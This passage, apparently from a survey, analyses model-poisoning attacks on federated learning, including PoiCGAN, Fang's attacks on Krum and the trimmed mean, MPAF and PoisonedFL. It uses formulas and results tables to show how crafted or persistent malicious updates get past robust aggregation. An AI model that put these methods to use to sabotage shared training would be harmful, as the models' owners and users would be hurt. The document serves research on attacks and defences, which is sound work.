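For its images to pass as real, the generator has to make them resemble those the discriminator was given with the target label, most of which show the source class. It therefore produces new images that look like the source class but carry the target label. Some may be harmless, because the images with the target label include genuine examples of the target class, and copying those would produce correctly labelled images. The printed loss for the generator has the wrong form, since minimising it would make the images easier to identify as fake. This is probably a misprint, as the published images grow more realistic during training.

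In PoiCGAN, the attacker trains a generator to produce realistic images, but no part of that training measures the federated model's error. The attacker optimises how the mislabelled data looks and relies on the wrong labels to damage the model. PoiCGAN is therefore not a learned attack in the sense used here, even though its generator is a trained network.

Liu and colleagues tested PoiCGAN on three industrial image sets with 20 clients, 40% of them dishonest. From round 50 to round 200, the dishonest clients trained only on poisoned images. The attack's success rate averaged 83.97%, 15.57 to 30.8 points higher than the rates for three earlier attacks, including targeted label flipping. The abstract describes 83.97% as the improvement over the earlier attacks, but the detailed results show that it is PoiCGAN's own success rate.

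An untargeted attacker would rank the attacks in the opposite order, because PoiCGAN reduced overall accuracy by about 8.9 points on average, whereas the earlier attacks reduced it by more than 20. Liu and colleagues count the smaller loss as an advantage because it makes the attack harder to notice. Their results are therefore evidence that generated data can cause a chosen mistake more often than flipped data, but not that it does more general damage.

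PoiCGAN also got past defences more often. Its success rate averaged 67.17% against Krum and two other defences, while the earlier attacks averaged between 16% and 30%. One likely reason is that its updates look more like honest ones. On a set of power-line images, Liu and colleagues reduced each client's model to two dimensions and measured the distance between the centres of the honest and dishonest groups. The distance was about 5.6 times shorter for PoiCGAN than for targeted label flipping.

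As the generator was trained for longer, the attack's success rate rose and then fell, with 200 training rounds giving about 80% on a set of material textures. Images from an undertrained generator barely resembled the source class, while too much training made them so similar to real source images that, as Liu and colleagues point out, the attack was essentially label flipping. The best poison was thus an imperfect copy with the wrong label, which suggests that the advantage over label flipping comes from the imperfection. An attacker might get much the same result without a generator, by blurring real source images or adding random noise to them before changing their labels. That would be the right baseline for PoiCGAN, with the amount of blur or noise tuned as carefully as the generator's training time.

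## Crafted updates against random updates, with and without robust aggregation

In model poisoning, an attacker can either compute a malicious update or draw one at random. How much computing it helps depends largely on how the server aggregates updates. If the server takes a plain mean with no size limit, the attacker can make up for a random update's poor direction by making it larger, but robust aggregation prevents this.

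### Under a plain mean, size can replace direction

Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the model's parameters and the best possible ones, and that this distance is currently 1. One of 100 equally weighted clients is dishonest and sends a vector of length $R$, which moves the average by $a = R/100$. If the vector is crafted to point directly away from the best parameters, the loss rises by $(1+a)^2 - 1 = 2a + a^2$. In a model with many parameters, a random vector is almost perpendicular to that direction, so the loss rises by only about $a^2$. The crafted vector does about $1 + 2/a$ times as much damage as the random one.

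| Length sent, $R$ | Added loss, computed direction | Added loss, random direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0001 | 201 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 10,000 | 1.02 |

A random vector of length 173 does as much damage as a computed one of length 100. At a length of 10,000, the direction hardly matters. Either vector would make the model useless, so the error rate would not show the remaining difference.

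Computing the direction is still useful when the attacker wants to keep the updates short. Fang and colleagues sent updates crafted for the trimmed mean to a server that used the plain mean. These updates stay close to the range of honest values, yet they raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.54 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.69 with full knowledge. The optimised images that took ten days to compute raised it to only 0.15 in the same test.

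### Random and learned attacks under differential privacy

Wang and colleagues compared one random attack with four learned ones on three systems for local differential privacy. Two of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server used no filter. In LDPSGD, each client caps the length of each example's gradient at a fixed limit and adds Gaussian noise. PrivateFL does the same, but each client also keeps a private layer that adjusts its inputs. In LDP-FL, clients randomly replace each parameter with one of two permitted values.

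Two of the learned attacks use reversed training, in which the dishonest clients train to raise the loss on their own data. The other two aim at a particular harmful model, $\theta_{\text{target}}$, which the attacker also obtains by reversed training. The attacker estimates what honest clients will send, $\theta_{\text{est}}$, by training normally, and then uploads

$$\theta_{\text{adv}} = \frac{N\theta_{\text{target}} - (N-n)\,\theta_{\text{est}}}{n}$$

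where $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ the number of dishonest ones. With 2 of 20 clients, this is $10\,\theta_{\text{target}} - 9\,\theta_{\text{est}}$, so the attacker multiplies the gap between the two models by ten to offset the averaging. Each attack has one version that goes through the privacy mechanism, as honest clients do, and one that skips it. The table gives error rates in percent.

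| System | Data and network | No attack | Random | Reversed, with privacy noise | Aimed, with privacy noise | Reversed, without | Aimed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD | MNIST, small | 5.24 | 30.94 | 84.70 | 88.65 | 88.65 | 88.65 |
| LDPSGD | Fashion-MNIST, small | 22.37 | 40.00 | 55.88 | 90.00 | 55.37 | 90.00 |
| LDPSGD | CIFAR-10, small | 48.63 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 89.96 | 83.12 | 90.00 |
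| LDPSGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 36.75 | 54.03 | 60.57 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| PrivateFL | MNIST, small | 5.07 | 27.41 | 86.08 | 88.65 | 89.94 | 90.20 |
| PrivateFL | Fashion-MNIST, small | 22.22 | 39.55 | 48.94 | 90.00 | 60.02 | 90.00 |
| PrivateFL | CIFAR-10, small | 49.28 | 75.63 | 82.33 | 89.97 | 82.39 | 90.00 |
| PrivateFL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 37.00 | 54.80 | 59.34 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
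| LDP-FL | MNIST, small | 11.31 | 56.31 | 64.10 | 89.06 | 88.30 | 87.23 |
| LDP-FL | Fashion-MNIST, small | 18.88 | 55.26 | 48.27 | 89.03 | 87.01 | 87.90 |
| LDP-FL | CIFAR-10, small | 32.92 | 60.79 | 71.85 | 83.11 | 88.86 | 89.54 |
| LDP-FL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.66 | 31.63 | 53.53 | 86.02 | 51.89 | 84.79 |

In 11 of the 12 rows, at least two learned attacks reach an error rate of 87% or more. Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 have equal numbers of test images in each of ten classes, so a model that always gives the same answer is wrong 90.00% of the time. MNIST's classes are slightly uneven, and a model that calls every digit a 1 is wrong 88.65% of the time. Three of the attacks on LDPSGD's digit recogniser produce exactly this error rate. Since all three reduced accuracy to the level of a constant answer, finding out which is more damaging would require a test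 with fewer dishonest clients or fewer attacked rounds.

The random attack never reached the floor, so comparing it with the mildest learned attack, reversed training with privacy noise, is more informative. That learned attack added 0.8 to 3.6 times as much error as the random one. On CIFAR-10 with the small network under LDPSGD, the two added almost the same error, at 25.6 and 25.2 points. The aimed attack with privacy noise added 41.3 points in the same setting, but it also multiplied its vector by ten.

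The printed formula for the random attack leaves the length of its vectors unclear in LDPSGD and PrivateFL, so those eight rows are weak evidence about vectors of equal length.

Random and learned attacks are better matched under LDP-FL, where each parameter takes the value $c + b$ or $c - b$, and $c$ is the centre of the range the server sets for that layer. All valid uploads are therefore equally far from the centre. The random attack sends random binary vectors, and if their two values stand for $c + b$ and $c - b$, its uploads are as far from the centre as the learned ones. Random uploads nevertheless did more damage on Fashion-MNIST than reversed training with privacy noise, at 55.26% against 48.27%. Wang and colleagues suggest that LDP-FL's aggregation is unusually sensitive to disturbances from clients.

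The random uploads may have done more damage than reversed training because they kept pulling the model in the same direction. An honest client picks between the two values with probabilities that make its upload equal its true parameter on average. A client that picks with equal probability sends the centre, $c$, on average. Two such clients out of 20 pull every parameter a tenth of the way towards $c$ in each round, so after ten rounds without correction only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of what the model had learned would remain. Reversed training starts from the current model and moves it only slightly in a harmful direction.

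### What crafted updates optimise when the server filters

The strongest attacks under the plain mean can have almost no effect when the server filters updates. When 3 of 20 clients were dishonest, in training with LDPSGD on Fashion-MNIST, and the server used Multi-Krum, the error rate was 22.37% without an attack and 22.51% with the aimed attack without privacy noise. Reversed training with privacy noise, which had been much weaker under the plain mean, raised the error rate to 30.58%. When the server used the trimmed mean, the error rate was 34.69% with the aimed attack and 32.10% with reversed training.

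An attacker facing a filter has to give up some size to get an update accepted. Fang and colleagues build the filter into the objective. Let $w$ be the model the server would produce this round without an attack, and $w'$ the model it produces under attack. For each parameter $j$, $s_j$ is +1 if honest training would increase it and −1 if honest training would decrease it. In every round, the attacker solves

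$$\max_{w'_1,\dots,w'_c}\; s^{\top}(w - w')$$

where $w'_1, \dots, w'_c$ are the models the $c$ dishonest clients send. Fang and colleagues call this a directed deviation. It contains no loss function, so the attacker needs no test data and assumes that undoing honest progress will raise the error.

In the best attack on the trimmed mean, all the dishonest clients send values below the smallest honest one if honest training would increase the parameter, and above the largest otherwise. With 20 dishonest clients out of 100 and 20 values trimmed at each end, the server discards the 20 poisoned values and the 20 honest values at the opposite end. If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the remaining 60 lies about $0.42\sigma$ from the honest mean. The attack therefore reverses the parameter's movement whenever honest clients would have moved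 it by less than $0.42\sigma$. The same values shift the median by about $0.31\sigma$.

Once a random attacker's values are outside the honest range, moving them further out does no more damage. If 20 clients send large independent noise, about half of their values fall above the honest range and half below. The trimmed mean then typically shifts by less than $0.1\sigma$, and the shift is as likely to help the model as to harm it.

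Against Krum, the attacker has to get one crafted model selected. Fang and colleagues take the model the server last sent out, $w_{\text{old}}$, and send back $w_{\text{old}} - \lambda s$. They set $\lambda$ to an upper limit and halve it until Krum would choose the resulting model. The other dishonest clients send near copies, so the crafted model appears to have many close neighbours.

A rough calculation shows how much the copies help. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around their average at a typical distance $\rho$, so that two of them are about $\sqrt{2}\rho$ apart. Krum scores an update by summing its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours, so an honest update scores about $156\rho^2$. A crafted update at distance $D$ from the honest average has 19 neighbours at almost zero distance and 59 honest ones, so it scores about $59(D^2 + \rho^2)$. Krum selects it if $D$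 is below about $1.28\rho$. Without the copies, the limit would be about $\rho$.

A Little Is Enough, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, relies on some honest updates being more extreme than the attacker's. The attacker subtracts $z$ standard deviations from the honest mean in every parameter. With 100 clients, 20 dishonest ones need 31 of the 80 honest ones to lie even further out in the same direction to make a majority of 51. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this holds up to $z \approx 0.29$. The update is very hard to distinguish from an honest one, but the attacker subtracts in every parameter regardless of which way honest training is moving it.

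Min-Max starts from the mean of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a chosen direction. The crafted update can be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The direction can be the negative of the mean update, of its signs, or of the standard deviations. The attacker picks the direction by a rule and optimises only the distance.

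Projected gradient ascent uses the loss to optimise the update's direction. The attacker takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back into an allowed region, and repeats. Wang and colleagues use this method in their adaptive attack. Against Multi-Krum, the allowed region is a ball centred on the geometric median of the honest uploads, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The ball's radius is the distance from the median to the closest honest upload. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker keeps each parameter within the range left after trimming the honest values. Both versions require the attacker to intercept the honest clients' uploads.

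The next table uses the same idealised federation of 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest, to show how differently these attacks spend their budget.

| Attack | What the attacker maximises | Approximate distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Deviation that enough honest clients exceed | $0.29\rho$ |
| Min-Max | Distance, within the honest updates' largest separation | $\rho$ |
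| Fang, for Krum | Movement against honest progress, if Krum selects it | Up to $1.28\rho$ |
| Fang, for the trimmed mean, partial knowledge | Movement against honest progress after trimming | $3\rho$ to $4\rho$ |

### Measured results against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median

Fang and colleagues tested their attack with 100 clients, 20 of which attacked in every round. Each client took one training step per round, and the data were moderately non-IID. The server knew how many clients were dishonest, which favours the defence. They averaged the results over 50 runs. CH-MNIST contains images of colorectal cancer tissue in eight classes. The breast-cancer task is to predict from 30 measurements whether a patient has cancer.

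| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Crafted, full knowledge | Crafted, partial knowledge | Label flipping | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| | Median | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
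| | Median | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | Krum | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Median | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Results were similar for neural networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Over all 15 combinations of task and rule, the full-knowledge attack added at least 0.13 to the error rate, while the Gaussian attack added at most 0.08. The Gaussian attack had its largest effect on CH-MNIST under the trimmed mean. This may be partly because each client has only about 40 training images, so losing honest contributions does more harm, and partly because the network is deeper than the others. Even here, the partial-knowledge attack added more than six times as much error as the Gaussian one.

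Label flipping came close to the crafted attack on the breast-cancer data under Krum, at 0.14 against 0.17, a gap of three or four of the 114 test patients. With two classes, flipping every label roughly reverses a client's gradient early in training. If a model gives a patient a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the model's output is −0.5 for one label and +0.5 for the other. So flipping supplies much of the direction that the crafted attack has to compute. But under the trimmed mean and the median, flipping added only 0.03 and 0.01 to the error rate, while the full-knowledge attack added 0.13 and 0.15.

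The choice of final model also affects the comparison. For the MNIST network under the median, label flipping raised the error rate from 0.06 to 0.16 when the server kept the last model. When the server kept the model with the lowest test error from any round, label flipping did no damage. The error rate under the partial-knowledge attack fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while the rate under the full-knowledge attack stayed at 0.32.

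### Direction matters less under Krum

The Gaussian attack is a weak baseline because its updates resemble honest ones. Fang and colleagues also ran a more revealing comparison, on MNIST with logistic regression, in which they replaced the directed objective with one that maximises the size of the deviation regardless of direction. The attacker still controlled 20 clients and had full knowledge.

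| Objective | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Largest deviation in any direction | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Largest deviation against honest progress | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Under the trimmed mean and the median, the undirected attack did no damage, even though its values also lay outside the honest range in every parameter. The directed attack differs only in placing its values on the side of that range that opposes honest training. Comparing these two attacks therefore gives much stronger evidence that computing a direction helps the attacker than the comparison with Gaussian updates does.

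Under Krum, the undirected attack did slightly more damage than the directed one. The undirected attack subtracts the same amount from every parameter, so its direction does not depend on the data. The attacker needs only to find an update length that Krum will select and have the other clients it controls send near copies. Krum then uses the crafted model as the result of the round, without averaging in any honest updates.

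The gap between 0.13 and 0.80 under Krum may therefore be due more to coordination and length than to direction. In the Gaussian attack, each client draws its update independently and does not try to be selected. A fairer random attack would have all 20 clients send near copies of one random vector and choose its length by the same search. If this attack came close to 0.80, computing the direction would add little against Krum.

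### Partial knowledge and wrong guesses

An attacker with partial knowledge has to estimate the direction of honest training from the clients it controls. For the MNIST network under the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues found that the attacker guessed 72% of the signs correctly with 50 clients in the federation and 76% with 100, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A fifth of the clients were dishonest in both cases. If every parameter mattered equally, getting 76% of the signs right and 24% wrong would produce a net push 52% as large as getting them all right. The partial-knowledge attack added 0.08 to the error rate in this setting and the full-knowledge attack added 0.17, so partial knowledge produced 47% as much added error. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, since error does not rise in proportion to the push.

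On MNIST with logistic regression, an attacker with partial knowledge kept 88% of the added damage under Krum, but only 28% under the trimmed mean and 38% under the median. This fits the finding that direction matters less under Krum. Information about other clients helps the attacker most when the rule combines many updates and the attacker must push each parameter in the right direction.

The attacker may also guess the wrong aggregation rule. The next table gives error rates for partial-knowledge attacks on MNIST with logistic regression, from a separate set of runs.

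| Updates crafted for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The trimmed-mean attack has no effect on Krum, because its values lie three to four standard deviations from the mean in every parameter, which puts its updates at three to four times $\rho$ from the honest average. In the idealised calculation, Krum accepts a crafted update only up to about $1.28\rho$ away. Updates crafted for Krum, by contrast, still add 0.03 to the error rate under the trimmed mean and 0.05 under the median. They also raised the error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 under Bulyan, a rule that applies Krum repeatedly and then a form of trimmed mean. An attacker who considers Krum, the trimmed mean and the median equally likely would do better to prepare for Krum.

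A server can weaken some crafted attacks further by testing the updates it receives. Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 labelled images and had it discard the 20 updates that most increased the loss on those images. Under the trimmed mean, the attack crafted for that rule then left the error rate at 0.12, the same as without an attack. Under Krum, the attack crafted for Krum still produced an error rate of 0.58, down from 0.72. Testing updates directly for damage can thus remove the advantage of crafted updates over random ones, though it did not do so under Krum.

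### Blind and informed attacks in newer tests

Zhang and colleagues tested blind and informed attacks against a large set of defences. Informed attacks also use what the attacker knows about other clients. The blind Gaussian attack replaces the whole update with noise centred on zero, so unlike the Gaussian attack of Fang and colleagues, it does not imitate honest clients. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the defences when each client sends the gradient from a single training step. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

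| Data | No attack | Gaussian noise | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 96.9% | 58.0% | 88.7% | 87.2% | 67.6% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 93.7% | 66.2% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 74.7% | 52.1% | 74.4% | 67.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 63.0% | 42.8% | 57.7% | 49.9% | 29.1% |

Random noise did more damage than all three informed attacks when clients held similar (IID) data. On non-IID data, at least one informed attack did more damage than random noise, as expected from the distance limits, because a crafted update can deviate further without standing out when honest updates lie further apart. The pattern was less regular when clients trained for several steps between uploads. In that setting, A Little Is Enough did more damage than random noise on MNIST even with IID data, while on non-IID CIFAR-10 random noise was still slightly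 more damaging than the Fang attack, with accuracy at 52.4% against 54.8%.

These averages do not show that random noise beats robust aggregation, because they can hide large differences between defences. An average of 58% could mean that a little over half of the defences kept 97% accuracy while the rest fell to 10%. Zhang and colleagues say that Krum, the median and similar rules can limit the effect of such noise, while defences that only look for outliers suffer more. The damage also depends on the variance the attacker chooses, since noise with a larger variance does more harm wherever the server lets it through. The version of the Fang attack they describe is the one for Krum, so against many of the other defences the attacker has assumed the wrong aggregation rule.

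Wang and colleagues report that their adaptive attack did more damage than random uploads in most tests with Multi-Krum. One exception was LDP-FL on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, where random uploads raised the error rate to 87.3% and the adaptive attack raised it to 82.7%. Both models had almost stopped working, so the ranking of the two attacks in this test means little.

In 2026, Abed and colleagues published results for individual aggregation rules. They used 20 clients, four of them dishonest, and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. Their informed attackers saw every honest update. The next table gives the accuracy lost to each attack on non-IID data, in percentage points. Negative values mean that accuracy improved.

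| Attack | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on own update | 2.92 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| Sign reversal | 9.63 | 9.24 | 8.02 | 3.02 |
| A Little Is Enough | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.11 | −9.75 |
| Min-Max | 2.02 | 2.25 | 3.97 | −0.90 |
| Fang | 0.81 | 3.99 | 7.34 | 3.65 |

Under the plain mean, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy more than any of the three informed attacks. Those attacks limit their changes to avoid being filtered out, which doesn't help against the mean because it has no filter. Under the trimmed mean and the median, Min-Max and Fang did more damage than the noise. With the median, Fang reduced accuracy by 5.7 points more than the noise did.

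The noisy updates were also much larger than honest ones. Abed and colleagues' own defence can reject an update for its size if at least two of its four weight matrices have changed by more than 2.5 times the typical amount, and it excluded 93% of the noisy updates. The noise may not explain all of the accuracy lost under mean aggregation, because halving its scale barely changed accuracy (74.33% instead of 74.65%). The figures appear to come from a single run per attack, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

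Reversing the sign of the update, which requires no information about other clients, did more damage than every informed attack under the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. A simple rule that supplies a harmful direction can therefore do more damage than an optimisation designed mostly to avoid detection. This result depended on the data. With IID clients, Min-Max caused a loss of 3.3 to 3.7 points under those three rules. Sign reversal caused a loss of 3.2 points under the mean but only 1.3 under the trimmed mean and the median, and Gaussian noise never caused a loss of more than 0.6.

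Under Krum, the A Little Is Enough attack raised accuracy from 45.53% to 55.28%. Krum normally adopts one client's update, which represents the other clients poorly when each holds different classes. The crafted update starts from the average of all the honest updates, and with four dishonest clients out of 20, the usual formula moves it by only about 0.16 standard deviations. If Krum selects it, the server receives something close to the honest average instead of a single client's update.

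## Why a fixed random direction can beat optimisation repeated each round

Most of the attacks in the previous section compute a new update each round to do as much harm as possible in that round. But training can last thousands of rounds, and one malicious update may undo the effect of the one before it. An attacker can avoid this problem by picking one direction at random and pushing the model that way in every round. In some tests, this attack has done far more damage than attacks that optimise again each round.

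### How steps add up over a training run

If an attack moves the shared model by a step of length $\delta$ in every round, the total distance depends on whether the direction changes. When the attacker draws a new random direction each round, the steps partly cancel, and the typical distance after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}\,\delta$. When the direction stays fixed, the distance is $T\delta$. After 1,000 rounds, the model is about $32\delta$ away with new directions and $1{,}000\delta$ away with a fixed one. Near the end of training, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the fixed direction adds about 1,000 times as much loss, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

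An attack can also fall between these extremes. Suppose each parameter's push keeps its size but reverses sign with probability $f$ each round, independently of earlier reversals. The distance is then about $\delta\sqrt{T(1-f)/f}$ when $T$ is large and $f$ is not close to zero.

| Share of signs that reverse each round | Distance after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% (new random direction) | $32\delta$ |
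| 40% | $39\delta$ |
| 10% | $95\delta$ |
| 0 (fixed direction) | $1{,}000\delta$ |

These distances assume that honest training does not pull the model back. Suppose it removes a fraction $r$ of the displacement each round. A fixed push then moves the model no further than $\delta/r$, where the pull cancels the push, while fresh random pushes keep it at a typical distance of $\delta/\sqrt{r(2-r)}$. These distances are $100\delta$ and $7\delta$ if $r$ is 1%, and $10\delta$ and $2.3\delta$ if $r$ is 10%. The fixed push therefore has the largest advantage when honest clients repair damage slowly.

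Gradient descent corrects errors quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and hardly at all where it is flat. If most directions are flat, most of a random push remains uncorrected. Such a push also does little harm at first, so the attacker has to move the model a long way to damage it.

### A fixed destination

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, suspected that cancellation between rounds was weakening simple attacks. Their attacker creates fake clients, which hold no data and see only the models the server sends out. Cao and Gong tested two baseline attacks, in which the fake clients send updates multiplied by a large factor. The random attack uses Gaussian noise as the update, and the history attack uses the reverse of the model's last movement.

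Cao and Gong's own attack, MPAF, chooses an untrained model $w'$ with random parameters and pulls the shared model towards it in every round. Each fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) treats MPAF as the simplest attack of its kind, because it requires so little knowledge and ability.

With 1,000 honest clients and a plain mean, ten fake clients were enough for any of the three attacks to reduce the model to random guessing. When the server used a trimmed mean instead, 100 fake clients using MPAF lowered accuracy on the Purchase shopping records by 32 points, while the two baselines lowered it by at most 4. On Fashion-MNIST, MPAF still lowered accuracy when the server combined the trimmed mean with norm bounding. Accuracy was 68% at the threshold that worked best against the attack, compared with 85% without an attack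 or norm bounding.

MPAF pushes towards the same model $w'$ in every round, but the direction of the push can change. A step may carry a parameter past its value in $w'$, and the attack then pushes it back.

### How often optimised attacks reverse themselves

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the share of signs in the fake clients' updates that flipped from one round to the next, using MNIST and trimmed-mean aggregation. For MPAF, the share stayed above 35% throughout. For the Fang attack, which pushes each parameter opposite to the direction honest updates would move it, the share was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds and above 40% in the last 1,500 or so.

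If the attack lowers a parameter by 0.01 in one round and raises it by 0.01 in the next, the changes cancel. By the formula above, 1,500 rounds with 40% reversals move the model about as far as 47 steps in a fixed direction. The measured error fits this pattern, as it was high while the Fang attack's direction was fairly consistent and fell as reversals became more common, and training ended with an accurate model.

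However, the attack's failure may partly cause the reversals. Honest updates have a steady direction early in training, but they are mostly noise once the model has nearly converged, so an attack that opposes them changes direction as often as they do. Computing the Fang direction early in training and then keeping it fixed would show how much damage the reversals prevent, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

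### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, starts by drawing a sign vector $s$, which assigns +1 or −1 to each parameter at random. All the fake clients use the same $s$ in every round. Each sends

$$\lambda_t\,(v_t \odot s), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The vector $v_t$ has length 1 and sets the relative size of the push on each parameter. The attacker estimates it from the model's last movement after subtracting the fake clients' own contribution, so parameters that honest clients change a lot receive larger pushes. The factor $c_t$ starts at 8, which makes the fake update eight times as long as the model's last movement.

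The attacker then checks whether the updates are affecting the model by comparing the signs of the model's movement over the last 50 rounds with $s$. If the server were discarding every fake update, about half the signs would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, the number of matches would average 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500. At the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use, the attacker would count it as success if about 50.12% of the signs matched. If fewer match, the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, but never lets it drop below 0.5.

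Xie and colleagues used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, with the server selecting 10% of all clients each round. They compared PoisonedFL with five informed attacks, including Fang, Min-Max and A Little Is Enough, which had access to every honest update. The random baseline sends new Gaussian noise each round, multiplied by a million. FLAME, one of the defences, groups clients by the angles between their models and excludes suspicious groups. The table shows error rates in percent. Of the five informed attacks, each row includes only the most damaging.

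| Data | Defence | No attack | Random | MPAF | Best informed attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 2.13 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 6.80 | 75.28 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2.14 | 3.02 | 11.27 | 6.79 | 88.73 |
| | FLAME | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.72 | 4.26 | 88.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 15.58 | 16.09 | 15.52 | 22.79 | 78.06 |
| | Trimmed mean | 15.36 | 18.90 | 26.57 | 28.29 | 85.36 |
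| | FLAME | 15.94 | 16.14 | 16.58 | 19.10 | 71.91 |
| Purchase | Multi-Krum | 11.09 | 12.07 | 12.11 | 17.04 | 73.59 |
| | Trimmed mean | 8.35 | 9.91 | 35.05 | 70.02 | 53.86 |
| | FLAME | 12.25 | 12.04 | 11.95 | 22.46 | 28.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 34.75 | 34.98 | 34.77 | 45.02 | 90.00 |
| | Trimmed mean | 34.68 | 34.78 | 67.73 | 53.45 | 90.00 |
| | FLAME | 37.52 | 36.44 | 37.00 | 43.26 | 80.12 |
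| FEMNIST | Multi-Krum | 25.63 | 26.21 | 25.97 | 32.31 | 95.18 |
| | Trimmed mean | 25.55 | 26.77 | 41.47 | 41.31 | 75.23 |

Under a plain mean, noise redrawn each round already reduces the model to guessing on every dataset, so keeping the direction fixed adds nothing. Across eight defences and five datasets, PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of the 40 combinations. In six more, PoisonedFL and at least one other attack both reduced the model to about guessing. It did clearly less damage than another attack only on Purchase with the trimmed mean, where the Fang attack produced an error rate of 70%.

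Xie and colleagues also measured how far the model trained on Purchase had moved from its starting parameters. With the trimmed mean, the distances were as follows.

| Attack | Distance moved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 9.91% |
| MPAF | 14 | 35.05% |
| Fang | 61 | 70.02% |
| PoisonedFL | 657 | 53.86% |

PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far as the Fang attack but did less damage. A random direction does little damage for a given distance, and PoisonedFL compensates by moving the model further. MPAF moves the model only a short distance, which fits its aim of pulling the parameters back towards the values of an untrained network, which are usually small.

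### What is random and what the attacker tunes

PoisonedFL's direction is random, and the attacker doesn't need to search for a good one. Xie and colleagues tried six different sign vectors on CIFAR-10, and the error rate was always between 88% and 90% under norm bounding and between 80% and 87% under FLAME.

The attacker keeps the same direction every round, which takes no computation, and tunes only the size of the update. Xie and colleagues tested how much the tuning matters by fixing the scaling factor at 100,000. On CIFAR-10, these updates did about as much damage as the tuned ones under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding. The random baseline, which also sends huge vectors, left the error rate within three points of its normal level under all three.

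This comparison nearly isolates the effect of persistence, though the two attacks differ in other ways. All the fake clients in PoisonedFL push in the same direction within a round, while those in the random baseline may each draw their own noise. About 24 fake clients take part in a typical round, so under norm bounding, independent draws would weaken the combined push by a factor of about $\sqrt{24} \approx 5$. Changing direction in each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 rounds would weaken the total push over training by a further factor of up to 100, so persistence is probably the more important difference.

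Oversized updates shift the trimmed mean in the same way as the Fang attack, by about 0.35 standard deviations when one client in six is fake and honest values are normally distributed. The shift is small in one round, but PoisonedFL repeats it in the same direction every round.

Size matters much more when the server discards whole updates. Under Multi-Krum and under FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, the tuned attack did far more damage than the oversized one. PoisonedFL therefore needs feedback to get past these defences. The optimisation problem that Xie and colleagues pose maximises the distance moved along $s$, and no step measures the model's error. By the definition used here, PoisonedFL is a persistent random attack with a tuned size. A baseline that redraws its noise every round badly understates the damage random directions can do.

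### XFED and its claim to need less information

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, report that dishonest clients can do more damage than optimised attacks without communicating or seeing anyone else's updates. Each one trains normally, producing a model $\phi$, and then sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

The attacker computes $\mu$ from the shared model's past changes. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds hardly affect. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. A second version of XFED replaces $\phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$ with a vector of the same length that keeps only the signs of $\phi$.

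The next table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, when 20 of 100 clients were dishonest. Mouri and colleagues did not run the Fang attack against FLAME.

| Defence | XFED | XFED, signs only | Min-Max | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
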